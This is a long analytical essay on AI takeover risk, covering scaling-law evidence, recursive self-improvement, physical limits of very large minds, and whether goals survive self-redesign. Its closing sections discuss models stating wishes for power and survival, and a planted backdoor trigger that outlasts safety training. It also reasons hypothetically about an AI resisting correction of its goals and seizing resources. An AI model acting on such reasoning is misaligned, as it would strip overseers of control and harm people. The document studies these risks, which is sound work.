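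The most dangerous period for people might therefore come before an AI is far larger than they are. An AI that can only just win has to use whatever method works, and it can't spare the resources to guard its opponents instead of killing them. Two of the causes of death that Christiano considers more likely, a takeover by a weak AI and a war between AIs, don't require an enormous system. Schmidhuber's AIs would have the whole galaxy open to them and people could no longer interfere, so the danger of a weak AI's takeover would have passed.

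If many AIs grow together, each could become enormous compared with people but stay about the same size as its rivals, so it could still lose most of what it hopes to win if it delayed by a few days. The near-absolute power discussed earlier, which makes bids for control so attractive, would also end this kind of race. An AI with that power could wait a month for humanity's sake, but would do so only if it cared enough.

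## Measurements of what scale adds to capability

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that an AI system becomes more capable as it grows. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models of different sizes.

### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on the token that came next, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0 if the model gave the token a probability of 1, and about 1.95 if it gave a probability of one in seven. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the average loss from the number of parameters or the amount of training data or computation.

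Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and that the shape of the network hardly mattered. This pattern held only when nothing else limited the model, and the gains shrank if the network or the data grew without the other. They saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

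"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommends that developers with ten times as much computation make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers then built larger and larger networks and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. An earlier study had recommended growing parameters faster than data, partly because it measured the loss partway through long training runs. Training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end, which lowers the loss further, so a model stopped midway looks worse than one whose training was planned to end there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. To test their conclusion,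 Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but more than four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

### A million times more of what?

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

- *L* is the average loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
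- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.
- *A* and *B* set how large the two extra losses are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much computation. The typical probability that the model assigns to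 the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

The same formula shows how much depends on which kind of scale grows. The last column uses a later correction of the constants.

| Model | Computation | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters and the data | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A million times the parameters, same data | 1,000,000 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
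| A thousand times the parameters and the data | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| No limit on either | Infinite | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With the published constants, making the network a million times larger on the same data helps less than making both the network and the data ten times larger, even though it takes ten thousand times as much computation. The lower rows are not reliable forecasts, because the fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters. But they follow from the best-known formula in the field, and they give very little support to the idea that greater size alone would make a network vastly better.

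In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants using 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The published constants fitted these points badly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their program had stopped searching for the best constants too early. The original constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens for each parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, so the practical advice did not change.

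But the limit *E* changed considerably. The original constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the model ten times Chinchilla's size, which is slightly below the corrected limit for a model of any size. The formula is therefore a better guide to dividing a budget than to how good an enormous model could become. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in how researchers train models and fit curves can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

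The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter applies only to a developer who wants the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more data than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The number of parameters has therefore become a poor guide even to how much computation went into a model.

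### From better prediction to new abilities

A fall in the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 doesn't show what the larger model can do. The loss is an average over every token, and only a few tokens may decide whether a proof is correct. Suppose one token in ten thousand is decisive, and the model's probability of getting it right rises from 10% to 90%. The model has become much better at proofs, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002.

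*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If such abilities are common, a company could train a larger model and find that it can do something dangerous that no earlier model had come close to doing.

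Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it will succeed about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits would therefore produce test scores that stay near zero and then climb steeply.

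This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. Many abilities that matter for safety require every step to be right, just as a proof fails if one line is wrong, so they could still appear abruptly. Measuring the steps separately, as the reply suggests, could give some warning, but only if the testers know which steps an attack or a discovery would need.

Researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities really exist, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, devotes a section to the question. It still reports abrupt improvements on particular tasks and describes them as hard to predict from smaller models. It also covers abilities of models that have learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that search for answers as they run, so "emergence" no longer refers only to the effects of size.

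### Tasks on which larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports on a public contest that offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. It describes 11 datasets from the contest and four likely causes of the decline. One is that a model may repeat memorized text instead of following its instructions. For example, a larger model asked to end a proverb with a different word may be more likely to give the usual ending because it remembers the proverb better. Larger models may also copy bad patterns in their training data, solve an easier problem that resembles the real one, or draw the wrong lesson from examples that are correct but misleading.

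Much of this inverse scaling did not persist in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the contest's eleven tasks on larger models, and on six of them performance fell with size and then rose again. When the prompt included one worked example, every task that had shown inverse scaling became either U-shaped or flat. These results are encouraging for the tasks, but they make it harder to predict larger systems from smaller ones, since the decline among the smaller models did not continue.

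Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 such problems in several standard tests, making up 4% to 11% of each test. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. The gap looks large partly because it covers only problems on which large models do badly. Among many hundreds of problems, a few would show this pattern by luck, but it recurred in four model families from different developers, which luck alone would not easily explain.

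More computation at run time can also make a model perform worse. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which more of this work lowers accuracy. The paper also cites earlier studies in which larger models showed more social bias and repeated more falsehoods. These problems involve what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and they show that size doesn't improve everything at once. The next measurements can't show whether a model's stated goals also change with its size.

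### How fast capability has risen

Any single benchmark soon stops being useful because the best models typically reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them. The index's units are arbitrary, as Globaia explains. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

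GPT-4 scored about 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored about 162, the highest in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Those data predate the new flagship models that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists for that month. The best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models that don't reason at length, the best score rose by about 6 points a year.

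In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change a few months sooner, with growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in the research group METR's separate measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Why size cannot take all the credit

The index lists several families of models that differ mainly in size. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes on the same day in July 2024:

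| Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 115 |
| 70 billion | 125 |
| 405 billion | 129 |

Size clearly helps in this family of models. A fifty-fold increase in parameters adds 14 points, though the smallest model's score is very uncertain. But the best models now gain that much in a single year. If a tenfold increase in parameters always added about 8 points, as it did on average in this family, getting from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 by size alone would take a network more than 30,000 times larger than GPT-4. This estimate is crude, and it would be lower if the training data grew too, but it suggests that something besides size produced much of the improvement.

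Other comparisons in the same data also show gains that didn't come from adding parameters. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a model with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons at length scored 145, about six points higher than the other, which scored 139. Falcon-180B, from 2023, scored 112, while Google's Gemma 4, from 2026, scored 142 with 31 billion parameters, about a sixth as many. Some of that difference could come from more training data, which is also a kind of scale.

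OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the first main model in its series to use less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher, at 150 compared with 138. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then train it further on more specific tasks (post-training). Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. In 2024, researchers found ways to teach models to reason during post-training, and these worked so well that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

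In Epoch's hypothetical example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training would produce an equally good model. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies from one test to another. Epoch also doesn't think GPT-5 was cheaper to develop overall. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments.

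According to the same article, most of the best models released between GPT-4 and September 2025 had used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. One of these, OpenAI's o3, scored 147, about 21 points more than GPT-4. The largest training runs were growing fivefold each year at that time, but they didn't always produce the best models.

Epoch AI has also tried to separate the two causes statistically, by comparing the capability of leading models with the computation used to train them. If a newer model matches an older one with less computation, the difference must come from better software, which here includes everything from the training method to the choice of data. The split is hard to make precisely, because the two causes affect each other. A method that does nothing for a small model may work well on a large one, and a large model can write training data for a small one.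 Epoch raises the question of whether the small model's training computation should then include the large one's, and has no simple answer.

### Whether growth will keep paying

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* offers evidence that greater scale still improves models. It uses eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Because they came out so close together, better methods should explain little of the difference between them. It uses the trend across these models to predict how much a model should improve with ten times the pre-training computation, which it estimates was the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or slightly better. On this view, companies turned to smaller models because they had found cheaper ways to improve them, and they could return to larger ones when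 those methods stopped producing gains.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and OpenAI had presumably improved its methods in that time. If better methods produced part of the gain, the extra computation produced less of it than the trend predicted. But the result is evidence against the stronger claim that pre-training a larger model no longer achieves anything.

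Epoch expected growth in training computation to resume. Developers had been increasing the computation for post-training about tenfold every four months. If post-training costs $2 million and pre-training costs $20 million, one such increase makes the two costs equal, and a second would raise the cost of post-training to $200 million. Epoch thought in September 2025 that this pace couldn't last much more than a year, after which reasoning models would need larger budgets to keep improving, much as earlier models did. It also thought growth could stall if developers ran short of good text or of suitable practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

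People who expect the gains from scale to flatten can point to how much computation further scaling takes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if GPT-5 had continued the old trend, its pre-training would have taken 10^27 arithmetic operations, enough to train the 2019 model GPT-2 a million times. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 still scored higher on Epoch's general index than Anthropic's best model of the previous autumn, so the extra computation may have produced broad improvement but not the particular skill that customers wanted most.

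More recent models have also been expensive for what they add. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and cost twice as much per token. However, price does not measure a model's size, and a few points near the top of a test can represent its hardest problems.

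The same article mentions that, among models whose parameters are public, Artificial Analysis found a strong link between size and accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. This makes sense because a network has to store what it knows in its parameters, while a method of reasoning might need far fewer of them. More parameters might therefore add less to the theorem prover's skill at proofs than to its knowledge of everything else, including how power stations work and who runs them.

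Both sides could be right about different quantities. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues implies that each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by less than the one before. Whether the abilities people care about also grow more slowly depends on how they relate to the loss, and no scaling law describes that relationship. Epoch's index kept rising steadily into the summer of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that overall progress has flattened, but the index can't show that larger models caused the rise.

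### Whether scale alone yields capability

With the method held fixed, models predict text better when their size and training data grow together, and the larger models in a family usually do better on tests. These gains from scale alone are much smaller than the total gains of recent years, and they nearly vanish if only the number of parameters grows. A theorem prover changed only by having a million times the parameters would probably be somewhat better at proving theorems, but these measurements give no reason to expect it to become a superintelligence.

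Scale also adds to capability indirectly. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training its released models or serving customers. A company with more computing power can try more ideas, and the ideas that work let it build better models of the same size. If AI systems came to do much of this research, a possibility discussed in the next section, the amount of computing power could matter a great deal even if no single network became much larger.

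Smaller systems also catch up with the largest ones. Epoch estimates that the best models' capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer. If a certain level of capability gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, keeping systems small would only delay when they reach that level.

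## Whether an AI could enlarge itself, and whether its goals would survive

So far, people have decided how large AI systems become. That could change if AI systems took over AI research, which Good expected to happen. Because his ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he didn't try to guess.

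"Unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine might improve on the last, but each improvement might take longer than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the machines get better at research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### When progress speeds up

A simple model makes this precise. Let *S* be the level of the software and *I* the total research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that

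*S* = *I*^*r*.

The exponent *r* measures how much software improves as research effort grows. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort, *I*, doubles the level of the software, *S*. If AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to *S*, each doubling of *I* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last.

To double the total again, the AI systems have to do twice as much research as they did for the previous doubling. But they now work 2^*r* times as fast. If *r* is exactly 1, they do twice the work at twice the speed, so the time stays the same. If *r* is above 1, their speed grows more than the work does and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the work grows more than their speed does and progress slows down. The table shows the difference if the first doubling takes a year:

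| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years | 8 years |

When *r* is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Nothing physical can double infinitely many times, so a limit that the model leaves out would eventually have to stop the acceleration. When *r* is 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and people have decades to notice what is happening.

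Developers could also assign some of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), diverting a constant share would only delay an explosion. In the simple model, diverting half the researchers makes every doubling take twice as long, but each one is still shorter than the last. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the diverted share would have to rise as the systems improved. With *r* at about 1.4, the share would have to reach 47% when the systems were ten times as capable as today's and 85% at a thousand times.

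### Whether ideas run out too quickly

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth of this kind would last. He discusses a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 paper projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same pattern, but it is now expected to level off at around 11 billion.

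Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. If chips doubled in capacity every two years over that period, their capacity grew about three-million-fold, while yearly research effort grew only about eighteenfold. That implies an *r* of about 5. If the products of the research also do the research, progress can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find.

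Other fields have very different values of *r*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort in the whole economy grows by about 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%, which implies an *r* of only about 0.3. We therefore can't infer from the history of other technologies whether AI research is above or below the threshold. And doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double an AI's intelligence, so even a high *r* for hardware wouldn't show that intelligence would explode. Thorstad reasonably asks what people mean when they say that machine intelligence has grown millions of times over.

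### Computing power and experiments

The simple model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting for results.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such bottlenecks. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

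Better methods might also need larger machines. Some evidence suggests that recent improvements in AI methods help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case, in which better methods stop helping once there is too little computing power to exploit them. An AI that wanted to become more intelligent would then have to acquire more chips and electricity, because better methods alone would not be enough. But researchers may have found methods that suit large machines only because they have had larger machines to work with every year. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other methods.

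A capable AI could help pay for its own growth, because better systems earn more money, which buys more chips. People can interrupt this loop by opposing new data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Progress might also accelerate in only a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than across all practical abilities. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also questions whether general superintelligence would arrive shortly after AI research is automated. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if the AI discovered a way to learn any new task from very few examples.

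### Evidence from AI companies

AI already does much of the programming at the companies that build it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve their successors faster.) Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When research decisions were compared, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

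An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing per day on coding agents in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used for AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The companies reported all these figures themselves, and most measure activity rather than progress. A company can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, or that their employers encourage using them, but not that models are improving any faster.

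Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software and the effort spent improving it have both roughly tripled each year, which would put *r* at about 1, though some estimates of software progress are much higher. But people and computing power made up most of that effort, so the answer also depends on how much research effort rises when the AI gets better.

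Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, described in the previous section. Tripling the efficiency of the software adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must roughly triple the research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point, compounded.

The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

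These averages could hide a recent change. If the last eight points had produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. I trust their method more than the 9% figure, which depends heavily on what a few employees said about their own productivity.

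METR has also tested AI agents directly, on a public project in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that six AI models then worked on the task separately, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. People had already optimized the training heavily, so further gains were hard for anyone to find. METR estimated that a person needed about 16 hours to make training another one per cent faster, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed.

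Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low apples may save a lot of work at first and then stop being useful once those are picked, however many robots its owner buys. A better robot could reach higher, so the comparison suggests that progress would come in spurts with each new model rather than hit a permanent limit.

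This evidence has little bearing on a different route to an explosion. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that a new kind of AI built on it would need far less computing power and would emerge suddenly. It cites the human brain as proof that such a design is possible. The brain does show that general intelligence can run on very little energy, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so we can infer little from it about how suddenly people or machines could find the same design.

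### The limits on a very large mind

An AI that kept improving might eventually want to be physically enormous. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) works out what known physics would allow for computers the size of planets and larger, sometimes called "Jupiter brains".

No signal travels faster than light. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* explains that a signal can therefore take up to 2*R*/*c* to cross a sphere of radius *R*, where *c* is the speed of light. That is about 43 milliseconds for a sphere the size of the Earth and about half a second for one the size of Jupiter. Delays within the human brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100, so an Earth-sized mind could think at human speed without much trouble. Sandberg puts the size limit for a mind that thinks at human speed at about 30,000 kilometres.

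A faster mind would have to be smaller, because signals take time to cross it. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, a signal crossing the Earth would seem to take about 12 hours, and one crossing Jupiter more than five days. By Sandberg's reasoning, such a mind could react as a whole only if it were no more than about 30 metres across.

Heat also limits a computer's size. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius but its surface only with the square, so a large solid computer has too little surface to cool itself. Sandberg calculates that a sphere producing one watt of heat per cubic metre would reach 1,000 kelvin, roughly the temperature at which its parts might fail, at a radius of 170 kilometres. The human body produces 100 watts in about 0.07 cubic metres. A solid sphere producing that much heat per cubic metre would reach 1,000 kelvin at a radius of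 only about 120 metres. Adding radiators or spreading the machine out would help, but spreading it out would lengthen the signal delays between its parts.

Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature. A computer can get around this partly by using "reversible" operations that erase nothing, though it still has to erase bits to correct errors. Sandberg uses these principles to sketch several designs, including these two:

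| | Zeus, a solid sphere | Uranos, a swarm around a star |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 9,000 km in radius | As wide as the Earth's orbit |
| Material | Carbon with 1.8 times the Earth's mass | Most of a solar system's solid matter |
| Power | 10 billion watts | 3 × 10^25 watts |
| Typical delay | 0.03 seconds | 11 minutes |

Whether an AI built Zeus or Uranos would matter a great deal to people. Sandberg would take the carbon for Zeus from the cores of giant planets or from stars, so an AI could build it without touching the Earth. Zeus would run on about as much power as ten large power stations produce. Uranos would use up the planets and collect the star's light. Physics allows both designs, so the physical limits on a large mind don't determine how much it would take from others.

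### One agent or many

A signal takes 11 minutes on average to travel between distant parts of Uranos. If each part thought a million times faster than a person, the delay would seem like 21 years. One part might not learn of another's plan until the other had carried it out and forgotten it.

Sandberg thinks such a system could still be a single mind. The human brain also has slow parts, and it leaves most of the work to fast, low-level systems, which the slower ones regulate when necessary. People feel they consciously decide things that these fast systems began hundreds of milliseconds earlier. A larger mind might have many more levels, the highest extremely slow, and still experience itself as a single mind.

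But Uranos might not act as a single agent even if it experienced itself as one. Each part would have to make an enormous number of decisions before it could consult the rest. If all the parts kept the same goal, these communication delays might not matter much. Distant parts of the theorem prover, for example, could work on separate problems and share their proofs later. But if the parts learned different things and changed themselves in response, their goals could diverge, and the centre would find out too late to prevent it.

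In that case it would be misleading to ask what the AI as a whole wanted from humans. One part might promise to leave people alone while another was already using their sunlight. The parts might also compete for energy and material. Sandberg expects competition within a civilization to drive its expansion, so the whole could keep growing even if no part wanted it to. People would then face something more like an economy than a single agent, and if a few parts cared about people, that might not protect them from the rest.

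An agent that valued its unity would have a reason to stay compact, or to keep its distant parts too simple to develop aims of their own. Growth could therefore become less attractive to such an agent beyond a certain size.

### Whether the goals would persist

An agent that redesigns itself has a reason to keep its final goals, as Bostrom's list of instrumental goals implies. The theorem prover, for example, would adopt a faster search method because it could then prove more theorems. But it would avoid acquiring a taste for poetry, because its future self would then spend time and computing power on poems instead of theorems.

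If this is right, an AI indifferent to people would stay indifferent however much it improved itself, because starting to care about them would also lead to fewer theorems. For the same reason, an AI that valued people's lives would turn down an upgrade that made it stop valuing them. The goals of the first system able to control its own redesign could then matter more than anything that happened afterwards. Mistakes in those goals would persist too, and the system would have a reason to stop people from correcting them.

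However, an agent can value its goals and still risk losing them. Suppose that an upgrade would make the prover a hundred times as productive, but has a probability *p* of giving it some other goal. The upgrade multiplies the expected number of theorems by 100 × (1 − *p*), so if the prover can only accept or refuse, it should accept whenever *p* is below 99%. A patient prover would test the upgrade first, but one racing against rivals might not have time. If it accepted a 5% risk at each of twenty upgrades, the chance that its original goal survived all of them would be about 36%.

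Testing might not be enough. A successor is useful because it can find plans that its designer can't, so the designer can't check in advance everything it will do. The designer would want a general proof that the successor is safe, but there is a mathematical obstacle. Suppose that both use the same axioms, and that the successor acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. To trust the successor, the designer has to prove that any action these axioms prove safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. The designer could therefore prove that *every* action is safe, which would make its proofs worthless.

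The designer can avoid this by giving the successor weaker axioms than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. It could also rely on strong evidence instead of proof, as people do, and accept some risk. So the theorem makes it harder for an ideal agent to be certain that its goals will survive self-improvement, but doesn't prevent it from improving itself.

Today's AI systems are in a worse position than this ideal agent. A neural network has no line of code stating its goal that it could copy into a new design. If it trained a successor, it would face the same difficulty as human developers, who may reward one thing and get a system that pursues another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and would make it much more important to shape how these systems behave. An AI might lose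 control of its successors in the same way, and if it understood this, it could have a reason not to build any.

A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent learns more about the world. Suppose the prover wants to prove as many theorems as possible from a set of axioms, and then discovers that the axioms contradict each other. In ordinary logic, contradictory axioms imply every statement, so proving theorems from them is no longer an achievement. The prover could switch to other axioms, but its goal doesn't specify which ones, so making the prover more intelligent wouldn't help.

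Care for people could run into the same problem. An AI that valued "people" would have to decide whether a software copy of a brain was a person, and whether someone it had gradually altered was still the same person. Its old goal might give no answer, and some of the possible answers would be fatal to people as they are now. Indifference seems more likely to survive a change in how the AI understands the world, because it doesn't depend on a concept of a person. If that is right, self-improvement would be more likely to destroy an AI's concern for people than to create it.

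An agent worried about losing its goals could grow by copying itself instead of redesigning itself. An exact copy starts with the same goals, so the agent wouldn't have to prove that they had survived. But a million copies need about a million times the chips and electricity, while a better design might need no more than the old one. An AI that cared more about protecting its goals might therefore want more of the resources that people also use.

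## How stated goals and consistency change with model size

An AI can protect its goals from change only if it has goals. Researchers have looked for goals in language models by asking the models what they would prefer. Some have asked models of different sizes the same questions, to see whether greater size alone makes a model more likely to favour its own survival or power.

### Asking models about power and survival

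Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential study of this kind in 2022. They used a language model to write the questions, which let them cover far more attitudes than they could have by hand. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, people who checked a sample of the political questions overwhelmingly agreed with the model about which answer a liberal would give. Models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, then answered the questions.

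Larger models more often gave answers that favoured seeking power. The smaller models chose the self-preserving answer about 50% of the time, as they would by guessing, while the two largest chose it about 60% of the time. Size seemed to have an effect of its own, because these models had not yet gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Astral Codex Ten reports that this further training made models more likely to express a wish for greater abilities, more power and less human oversight, but less likely to express a wish to copy themselves.

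A rise from 50% to 60% is modest, and it may have a cause other than a wish to survive. A model that has only learned to predict text answers a question by continuing the dialogue. People have written many stories in which an AI resists shutdown, and a larger model may simply be better at continuing them.

The trend also failed to appear in a later family of models. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) gave some of the same questions, covering power, survival, wealth and accepting correction, to versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The share of risky answers stayed between 37% and 48% across models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models also differed in some of their training settings, so this isn't a perfect test of size. But if greater size reliably made models state a wish for power, that effect should have appeared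 here too.

Canale then trained the models until they gave risky answers at most 5% of the time. Across the family, a model with ten times the parameters needed about 70% fewer examples. Each example took ten times as much computation, so the total computation roughly tripled. Most of the reduction in examples occurred among the smaller models, and there may have been none among the largest.

Hidden behaviour was harder to remove. Canale gave five models a response that appeared only after a secret trigger. Safety training that included the trigger removed the response at every size with 128 to 256 examples, but when the training left out the trigger, the response survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale had planted it in a part of the network that the safety training couldn't edit, which may have made it unusually persistent. Even so, developers can learn little about behaviour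 they haven't thought to test from how easily they can correct a large model's visible answers.

### Separating size from training

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever a user has said. How it changes with model size can depend heavily on the model family. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic. In Canale's test, agreement rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, mostly on political questions. But *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports agreement of only 53.7% for OpenAI's davinci and 53.5% for davinci-002, neither of which was trained on human feedback. Slightly different wording changed the figures to 56.7% and 52.6%.

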